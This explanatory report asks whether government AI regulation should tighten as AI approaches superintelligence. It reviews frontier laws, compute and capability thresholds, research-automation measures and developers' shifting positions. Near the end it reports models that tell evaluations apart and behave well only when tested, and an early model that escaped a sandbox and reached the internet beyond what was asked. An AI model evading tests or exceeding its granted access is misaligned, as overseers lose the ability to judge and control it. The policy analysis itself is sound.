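# Should government regulation change as AI approaches superintelligence?

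## What superintelligence and regulatory posture mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation is the set of laws and official practices that governments use to control how companies build, test, sell and use AI systems. It has mostly been light so far. Officials have treated AI as an ordinary and useful technology, relied largely on the laws that cover any other product, and added special rules for particular uses or for the largest developers. The dispute is over whether this approach can last as AI approaches superintelligence, a level of ability far above the best humans at almost all intellectual work. Positions in late 2026 are far apart. In an executive order published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Donald Trump said that America leads in AI partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome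 regulation". In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

### Superintelligence and the terms around it

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. This definition requires both breadth and a wide margin, so it excludes a chess program that beats every human but can do nothing else, as well as a system that only matches a competent professional in every field.

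In a 2023 post on governance, the leaders of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, described superintelligence as future AI systems dramatically more capable than even artificial general intelligence (AGI). The company's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

Nobody has settled how far beyond humans an AI must be to count as superintelligent. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", in a passage quoted by Giella. Guy Zidkia, who runs mylo AI, told Giella that surpassing the best human minds across virtually every field is enough. A law written for Zidkia's version would take effect much earlier than one written for Wang's.

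A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the frontier models of 2023 are now unremarkable. Legislators need a more fixed definition, so they usually define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them, as the think tank Third Way explains. Laws on frontier models therefore apply to today's large models, whether or not they are close to superintelligence.

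Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then continue the research. It could shorten the time between AGI and superintelligence from decades to something much less. It could also begin early, with systems that are excellent at machine-learning research and mediocre at other things, and it could stall. Wang treats it as a danger in its own right and finds it hard to imagine humans keeping control of it if it runs "fully unconstrained". OpenAI has proposed having it measured by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that evaluates frontier models, according to a commentary on the proposal from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

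The US government has since made the term ambiguous. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, notes that the order takes its definition from an existing AI statute and does not change the scope of current law. That statute covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set, which includes email spam filters. Usage is inconsistent even within the executive branch, where Giella found both terms on the same agency web pages, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". The order also directs the president's science adviser to draft a new statutory definition,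 so a future act on "Super Intelligence" might cover a handful of systems or all the software that counts as AI today. From here on, this report uses "superintelligence" only in Bostrom's sense.

### Regulatory posture

A government's regulatory posture is its general stance towards a technology. Four questions bring it out.

Regulatory postures differ in what they let a developer do by default. A software company may release a new program unless a rule forbids it, while a drug company needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a new medicine. Most AI today falls under the software default.

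*Who bears the burden of proof?* When a model's dangers are uncertain, whoever has to prove that it is safe or dangerous will often lose. In spring 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order that would shift this burden, with future models that have serious security implications "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". The order issued in June set up a voluntary scheme instead, as *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recounts.

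Regulatory posture includes whether control comes before harm or after it. Courts and fines work afterwards. They deter and compensate, provided that someone is left to sue and the company can pay. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has argued for federal testing, saying it would move policy towards preventing harm and away from relying mainly on accountability later (Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*).

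*Who decides?* It may be the company, a court, an agency or a legislature, and in a federal country it may be the national government or the states. OpenAI's Lehane wants critical decisions made "by democratic governments, not solely by frontier labs", and wants the states kept out of national security reviews. That argument isn't wrong just because OpenAI has an obvious interest in dealing with one regulator instead of fifty.

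Different answers to these questions give a range of postures, listed here from the mildest to the strictest.

| Posture | Default for developers | Burden of proof | Timing | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law only | Build and release anything | A victim or prosecutor must prove a breach of general law | After harm | Courts and existing regulators |
| Transparency rules | Build and release, but publish safety plans and report incidents | The state must prove that a developer hid something or broke its own plan | Disclosure before harm, penalties after | The developer, with officials watching |
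| Mandatory testing | Build freely, release once the tests are done | The developer must produce evidence about dangerous capabilities | Before release | Depends on who runs the tests and whether a bad result blocks release |
| Licensing | No building or release above a legal line without permission | The developer must show that the model is safe enough | Before training or release | A licensing agency |
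| Prohibition | No building in the forbidden category | Whoever wants the ban lifted must make the case | Before anything exists | A legislature, or states by treaty |
| State control | Private firms build only under government direction, or not at all | The government has to satisfy only itself, unless a law provides otherwise | Throughout | The government, as owner or manager |

The order is rough. State control comes last because it takes the most away from private developers, but a government running its own AI programme might push towards superintelligence faster than any company. Prohibition would be much stricter than state control for anyone worried about the technology rather than who owns it.

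Mandatory testing also covers a range of policies. A duty to run tests and file the results is close to a transparency rule. If an agency can refuse release based on those results, the requirement is effectively licensing.

A single law can also combine several postures. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the European Union's main AI law, lists nine practices that the law bans, such as social scoring. The law also sets special rules for high-risk uses, while most AI systems fall into its limited-risk or minimal-risk classes. People in the debate also change their positions. CSIS notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023. By July 2026, Lehane was asking for federal testing, audits and incident reports, and did not mention a licence.

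### Three interests in tension

Most arguments about regulatory posture are about how to trade off innovation, safety and public oversight. Innovation means getting useful technology quickly and cheaply. Safety means avoiding harm, above all catastrophic risk, which is the risk of mass death or damage on a very large scale. Public oversight means that citizens and their representatives know what developers are doing and have some say over it.

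California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to be able to completely shut down any model that passed certain risk thresholds, including modified copies. This is a sensible precaution against a dangerous model, but it brings safety into conflict with innovation because it is also a constant threat to any business built on the model. Industry opposed the bill, Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York included the shutdown requirement.

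Innovation and public oversight conflict over trade secrets. The more a company publishes about how it builds and tests a model, the more its competitors learn. Legislators have mostly dealt with this by letting developers redact sensitive passages from the safety plans they publish, but the public then can't tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing.

Safety and public oversight often support each other, but they can conflict, because a detailed account of how a model can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous to publish. Lehane's case for federal testing rests partly on federal experts' access to classified systems. Classified testing may well be better, but outsiders would have to trust its results without being able to check them. The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a voluntary pact that Trump and the heads of the largest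 AI companies signed in September 2026, has the same weakness without classification to justify it. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) observed that the companies appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

Some measures serve two interests with little harm to the third. Legal protection for whistleblowers is the clearest example. An employee who sees a company hiding a danger can report it without losing their job, and officials learn something they could not have found themselves. The protection does not delay product releases. Most of the frontier rules that CSIS compared include it.

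### The binding rules of December 2026

Four laws place binding duties on the developers of frontier models as such. One is European and three come from American states.

The EU's AI Act is the strictest of them. Its frontier duties fall on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which means roughly that a model's capabilities could do serious damage across the whole European market. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires those providers to do four things:

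- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, without undue delay;
- protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against attack.

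The risks include loss of control, chemical and biological weapons, and cyberattacks, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information and access to a model, require a provider to reduce a risk, fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and request that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it plans to start with technical talks and use these powers only if the talks fail. The frontier duties went ahead on schedule, but an amending package, the AI Omnibus, has postponed other parts of the act. The rules for high-risk uses will now arrive in December 2027 and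 August 2028, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported.

On the range of regulatory postures, Article 55 of the EU AI Act is a mild form of mandatory testing. The provider tests its own model, and the article does not require an official to approve a release. The act also leaves a gap, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Recursive self-improvement would happen with such models, inside a company and before any customer had seen them. The duty to assess risks from development narrows the gap, but it is unclear how much it helps with a model that never goes on sale.

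American state laws are lighter. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared the bills that followed the veto of SB 1047 and found that state legislators had turned from liability towards transparency. California's law came first. Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise the alarm. According to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, the act counts a risk as catastrophic if it could seriously injure more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage, and it covers a model evading its developer's control. The act does not limit models' capabilities. Brookings describes this as choosing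 disclosure over control or capability restrictions, in the belief that later policy will need the information.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes the same approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. According to CSIS, the act lacks the whistleblower protections found in most comparable rules. Early versions of both the RAISE Act and California's SB 53 required outside evaluation of models, but fierce opposition led to the requirement's removal. Both laws now require developers only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

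Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Those sums are small for a company that spends billions on computing. Disclosure to the state and whistleblower protection begin on 1 January 2027, but the safety framework and audits are not required until 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), so the first compulsory audits will probably cover models that do not exist yet.

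None of the three states requires permission to train or release a model. CSIS's comparison suggests that these bills passed when stricter ones failed because they largely mirror what the leading companies were already doing. Their main effect is to let states enforce what had been voluntary promises, which is a useful but modest change in regulatory posture. John Bailey defends this modest approach in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calling mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

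The future of the state laws is also uncertain, because Congress could override them, which is called preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 would have done so for three years. The Trump administration also favours preemption. No federal frontier law has followed, and CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* (2026) reported that in November, after the midterm elections, Pritzker was still asking the incoming Democratic Congress to write national AI safety rules.

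## How a law could tell that AI is near superintelligence

None of these four laws contains a test for superintelligence, and their duties stay the same however capable a model becomes. Rules that tighten as superintelligence approaches need a measure that officials can apply, that a court can check when a developer objects, and that gives warning early enough to be useful. Bostrom's definition describes superintelligence but doesn't provide a way to measure how close AI is to it. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed four measures: the computing used to train a model, the model's measured ability, the amount of AI research that AI does, and the size of the company.

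### Training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. California's SB 53 draws its line for a frontier model at 10²⁶, ten times higher. The developer does the counting, and a regulator can check the answer against the number of chips and the weeks they ran. The usual estimate is simple:

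training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it is trained on. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters, or six in total. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. This is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

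California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered a new model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. In December 2024, three months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the bill's threshold. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, so SB 1047 would not have covered V3 on either measure. In the company's own tests, V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the training computation.

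DeepSeek's case is extreme, but any fixed computing threshold becomes less effective as training becomes more efficient. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in a little over three years. The law will then no longer cover systems as capable as the ones it was written for.

Heavier use of computing at run time also makes the legal count of computing a worse measure of capability, because that count largely stops when training ends. Developers now get much of their models' performance by letting them reason at length before answering, or by running many copies at once. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token. A hundred thousand copies of V3, each producing 50 tokens a second, would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, more than three times what its training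 took. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who guesses that AI companies use their own models with roughly 10,000 times more computing than the public does.

Officials can adjust compute thresholds. The European Commission may designate a model that falls below 10²⁵, and SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise its compute figure from 2027. But Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that these thresholds will age poorly. They already have as a measure of how close AI is to superintelligence. Unlike the other measures, though, they can give the state notice of a model before it is trained, because a developer knows in advance roughly how much computing a training run will take.

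### Measured capability

The obvious alternative is to test what models can do. The best-known general measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR collects tasks, mostly in software and research, and times skilled professionals doing them. It then sets AI models the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

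Here t is the time the task takes a person, β describes how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which that chance is one half.

*How to game the METR plot* reports that the best model in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The rise isn't exactly 27-fold, because the two horizons come from different sets of tasks, but it is very large.

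A law could use this measure as a trigger, for example by setting the threshold at a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main developers, still stood by an extrapolation that reached that point in 2030 (Kwa, note for METR, 2026). At the November pace, a 27-hour horizon would grow to 167 hours in under ten months, reaching the threshold in autumn 2027. Legislators who had planned for 2030 would then have about three years less to prepare.

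The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed METR's data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human timings were systematically wrong. At the current pace, an error of that size shifts the date of crossing a threshold by a little over four months. That is tolerable for planning but much worse for enforcing a statute, because a regulator has to decide whether a particular model is over the threshold today. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A regulator with a 24-hour threshold could not have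 determined which side of it the model was on, and the developer could have contested the decision on those grounds.

The uncertainty comes largely from a shortage of long tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks took a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Long tasks are expensive to build and to time, since somebody has to pay an expert to spend days on each one. Models then improve until they pass nearly every task, and the collection can no longer be used to compare them. The November tasks address this, but with horizons doubling every few months, models will soon pass nearly all of those too.

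Time horizons also measure progress unevenly. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A law that treated each doubling as an equal step towards superintelligence would not be justified by the scale.

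Models can also score well on tests and still fall short at real work. A computer can check the answers to most of METR's tasks, and developers train models heavily on problems of this kind. One of METR's research *Notes* from March 2026 found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed the automatic tests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, although two of them lead Epoch's own index of general capability.

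Naam (2026) estimates the size of this gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At an 80% success rate, time horizons inferred from general capability scores were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure for work inside the company, and 41 times longer than Google's. The inferred horizons are extrapolations that METR didn't measure. Some of the companies' internal tasks may also be impossible for anyone, which would exaggerate the difference. Even so, the gap is large enough that it should worry anyone who wants to write "time horizon" into a statute.

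METR has started to test judgment as well. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimisation tasks. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are improving at this too. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it. These scores depend on experts' opinions, though, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Superintelligence in Bostrom's sense requires judgment at least as much as coding, so a law on superintelligence would most need the measure to work for judgment, where it is weakest.

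### Automation of AI research

Automation is the most relevant thing to measure, because recursive self-improvement would affect how quickly developers cover whatever distance is left.

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures, in two reports that share a title. The first, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The second, *Research acceleration* (November 2026), estimated that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time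 when writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model, as Udinmwen (2026) also noted in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

OpenAI could be said to have automated a quarter, a half or four fifths of its AI research, so whether it had passed a trigger set at "half of research tasks" would depend entirely on which tasks the law counted. The wording of the trigger matters just as much. In September OpenAI had an AI intern that could handle some jobs lasting days, and in October its agents still failed at more than half of the jobs lasting an afternoon. Both can be true, because the first describes what the system can do under direction and the second how often it succeeds alone. A company that wanted to stay below a legal threshold could report whichever measure kept it there. It could also give its agents harder work, which would lower their success rate even as they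 took over more of the research.

Research speed doesn't rise in proportion to AI's task success either. If AI did half of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only twice as fast. The remaining human work limits the speed, so research speeds up sharply as AI takes over the last tasks. If AI did 90% of the work, research would go ten times as fast.

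A law could use a direct measurement of the speed-up. METR tried to make one, with unusual access to internal data from the developer Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR thought capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR guessed perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. The finding led all of these forecasters to expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its automated researchers than only the best human team in the world. This is a poor legal test, because nobody outside the company can observe which it would prefer.

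Outsiders can't check METR's finding very well. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A regulator with legal powers could demand the documents but would still have to interpret them.

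Controlled experiments would rely less on a company's word. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants one of two AI models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, got as far in about 4.4 hours of work as the Opus 4.6 group did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A government laboratory could repeat this with every important model. However, one task is a narrow basis for a law, and the pilot compared the newer model with an older one, so it doesn't show how much faster researchers work with AI than without it.

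OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal law, says policymakers "currently lack reliable ways to measure progress" towards recursive self-improvement. It wants developers to share their measurements with CAISI, and it wants outside assessors to check those measurements using methods that CAISI develops. Those methods would have to exist before a legislature could safely write a legal trigger that relies on them.

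### Company size and spending

Ball would rather regulate companies than models. SB 53 already partly does this by reserving its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Accountants measure revenue and spending every year, and a company has little room to dispute its own audited accounts.

There is a good case for this approach. Much of what makes a powerful model dangerous or safe depends on the company: how well it guards the model's parameters against theft, how many copies it runs, what it lets them do internally, and whether employees can object. A law about models also has to be applied again to each release, and releases come fast. By Cotra's account, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. A threshold based on total research spending would also be harder to avoid with one cheap training run, because it would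 count the earlier research and experiments that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure left out.

Revenue and spending are very poor measures of how close a company is to superintelligence. A company can earn billions from mediocre models that sell well. A revenue threshold could also miss a company that reaches superintelligence before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, declared that its first product would be a safe superintelligence, so it could reach that goal without earning a dollar. A spending threshold would cover it. Neither threshold would cover a small group that downloads an open-weight model and makes it more dangerous. Company size is useful for deciding who must report to the government, but it is almost no help in deciding when the rules should become stricter.

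### Three hard cases

The measures give different results for three kinds of system: one that is superhuman in mathematics but weak at most other things, one that is very capable but never released outside the company that built it, and a team of agents that each fall below the legal threshold.

| Measure | Superhuman only in mathematics | Never released | Team of weaker agents |
|---|---|---|---|
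| Training compute | Catches it only if training was large | Catches it if duties begin with training | Misses it |
| Time horizon | Gives a high or low result depending on the tasks | Misses it unless testers get access | Misses it if testers run one agent alone |
| Research automation | Catches it if the mathematics speeds up AI research | Catches it if the company reports honestly | Catches it, since the team's work counts |
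| Company size or spending | Says nothing about the system | Catches a large developer | Catches a large developer that runs the team |

The mathematical system is an exaggerated version of existing models. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures of ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically. In a note for METR, Kwa reports that time horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, while those for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. Such a lopsided system does not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, but it might bring superintelligence closer than a well-rounded system would, because mathematics and programming are a large part of AI research. A single average score would hide this unevenness, so a law should require results for each field.

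The difficulty with unreleased models is mostly getting access to them. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had kept its old pace apart from a single jump, but this argument fails once internal models are included. A law that tests only products on sale therefore covers the wrong models during the period that matters. The EU act has this defect because it excludes research models. OpenAI proposes compulsory evaluation before public release and periodic outside assessments that would cover "highly capable internal deployments". The periodic assessments are the part relevant to judging how close AI is to superintelligence.

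Teams of agents are harder to assess because there is little evidence about them. Kwa notes that METR's original tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months require collaboration. A thousand agents that divide up a project, check one another's work and keep going overnight may achieve things that no test of a single agent would reveal. The sensible unit for a law to assess is the whole system as its developer uses it, including its tools, copies and computing budget. That makes testing more expensive, and the same model might be below the law's threshold when a customer uses it but above it when its developer does.

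### Testing for danger instead of general intelligence

A law doesn't have to establish how intelligent a system is to decide that it needs stricter control. A model that can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus is a catastrophic risk even if it does badly at unrelated tasks. Tests of dangerous capability start from a harm and look for the abilities that would cause it. OpenAI wants companies to evaluate their models for risks from cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend); and progress towards recursive self-improvement. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act also uses a list of what it calls "precursor" traits.

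Such tests suit the law better than a general score. Officials can explain to a court why finding and exploiting flaws in a power grid's software is dangerous, but they would need a theory to connect a composite intelligence score of 160 to any harm. The tests also work for the mathematical system, since they measure only the abilities that matter. And they don't require anyone to settle what superintelligence is, which should appeal to people who disagree about other parts of this debate.

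Tests for dangerous capabilities also have serious weaknesses. They cover only the dangers that somebody has thought to list, and *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) warns that AI systems may have capabilities that even their creators don't know about at first. This problem gets worse as systems move further beyond human ability. Testing a single model also wouldn't detect the concentration of power in a few companies, which is Ball's main worry. And although a bad result is strong evidence of danger, a model may pass only because the testers didn't try hard enough.

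Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. In a study also published in METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor compared 19 tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, with 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A model that can detect a test of its behaviour can behave well only during the test. This undermines tests for loss of control more than tests for, say, knowledge of virology, where the usual difficulty is getting the model to show everything it can do.

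The four general measures are best used to decide whom to test and how often. A government can use spending to identify the companies, compute to get notice of a large training run, and signs of faster research to decide when to bring the next test forward. Whatever rules a legislature chooses can then take effect when a test finds dangerous capabilities. If those capabilities grow as fast as time horizons, they increase about tenfold in a year, so an annual check, like the compliance check Illinois will require, would come much too late. At that rate, a government that needs six months to run its tests, hear an appeal and bring new rules into force would have to set the trigger at about a third of the level it fears.

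## The argument that government responsibility grows with capability

A legal trigger makes sense only if rules ought to tighten as AI improves. The main argument that they should has five premises:

1. The worst harm an AI system can do grows with its capability.
2. Some of that harm cannot be undone.
3. Developers do not bear the full cost of the harm, so competition leads them to take more risk than society would choose.
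4. Law that acts after harm, such as liability, cannot correct irreversible harm or collect damages larger than a company's worth.
5. Government can reduce the risk at an acceptable cost.

On this argument, governments should impose stricter preventive controls as AI becomes more capable. People who accept it can want almost no rules for a weak model and a licence requirement for a very strong one. They can therefore disagree about whether strict rules are needed yet.

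### Two developers who changed their positions

An early version of the argument appears in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), a post by the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They proposed that companies and open-source projects below a significant capability threshold should need no licences or audits, because the risks of AI at the time seemed similar to those of other internet technologies. Above the threshold, an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, would inspect systems, require audits, test them against safety standards and restrict their deployment. They argued that with existential risk, "we can't just be reactive", which anticipates the premises about irreversible harm and after-the-fact law. They did not say where the threshold should be.

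The law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin criticize the post in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, citing it as an example of Altman acknowledging catastrophic risks while lobbying against much meaningful regulation in the short term. The two tiers were certainly convenient for the company, since all its products fell in the lower one. But the post also committed its authors to strict control of the systems they were trying to build.

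Altman's public position has since moved away from that commitment. In the month of the post, he asked a Senate committee for an agency to license the most capable models. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. OpenAI partly reversed course in June 2026, when it proposed mandatory evaluation without a licence. A commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology found that the proposal described the preemption of state laws in far more detail than the thresholds and measurements that the rest of it would depend on. Altman and OpenAI stopped calling for government approval as OpenAI's models came much closer to the upper tier.

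Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has moved in the opposite direction. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) argues that transparency was the right policy when the dangers were vague. In 2023 and 2024 he could see that AI might help to make biological weapons or misbehave on its own, but nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Disclosure would produce the evidence for a better law later, so Anthropic supported transparency laws in California and New York, and then in Illinois. By June 2026 Amodei considered the risks "clearly here". He now wants frontier models to be tested and audited, as aircraft are, and wants government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails.

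Amodei is applying the same principle to new facts, so he hasn't contradicted himself, but he may have claimed too much. His principle was to regulate a risk once its shape was clear, and in June the only risk he described as having arrived was cyberattack. He wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI may not be far behind. His earlier standard therefore supports binding rules on cyberattacks and more patience about the other risks.

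Amodei would presumably answer that legislation is slow. Congress can take several years to act, and in that time, he says, AI can go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre. If a law takes three years to pass, a government that waits until a danger is clear will be three years late. That is a good reply, but it is also an argument against the policy he supported in 2025. He partly concedes this when he writes that the transparency measures were not enough but "felt like all that was possible". Anthropic, with its large safety staff, could also meet a testing requirement more easily than a small rival. But it had that advantage in 2025 too, so self-interest doesn't explain his change of position very well.

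### Capability and the worst harm

Amodei's main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but did not release to the public. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) call its ability to write exploits (working attacks on software flaws) a "step-change" over earlier frontier models. They were most concerned that the model could carry out a whole attack, from a flaw to a complete break-in. In Anthropic's tests on CyberGym, a benchmark of attacks on real software, Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, against 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, which is only about two months older (*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*).

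A 16.5-point gap is a poor measure of how much worse the possible harm became. An attacker who can manage all but one step of a break-in does no damage, but can do a great deal after learning the missing step. The worst harm therefore may not rise smoothly with test scores. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, urges policymakers to treat Mythos as a national security risk and notes that independent evaluations also found significant advances.

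Capability also changes who can do harm. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers* (2026) points out that only a few governments have ever controlled nuclear weapons, whereas AI spreads quickly among states, companies and private groups. Even if the most harm one attacker could do stayed the same, more people would be able to do it.

A serious objection is that defenders can use the same abilities. When Anthropic (2026) announced Mythos Preview, it set up Project Glasswing, which gave the model to companies such as Amazon Web Services, Cisco, JPMorganChase and Microsoft to secure critical software. Anthropic has since opened the programme to other security teams, with three tiers of access. If defenders repair flaws faster than attackers find them, a more capable model could leave everyone safer.

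But Glasswing helped defenders because Anthropic chose to give them the model first, which no law required. Defence is also unusually quick in computing, where a repair can reach millions of machines within days, faster than anyone can distribute a new vaccine. The premise is about the worst harm a system could do, and good defences in one field don't limit the harm it could do in others.

A different objection is that access matters more than ability, since a mediocre model in charge of a power grid could do more damage than a brilliant one that is cut off from the world. Perhaps, then, governments should regulate what AI is connected to rather than its intelligence. This would be persuasive if people alone decided what a model could reach, but a sufficiently capable model can obtain access that nobody gave it. In April, a researcher challenged an early version of Mythos to break out of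 an isolated system and send a message. It did so and then went further than asked, reaching the wider internet, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

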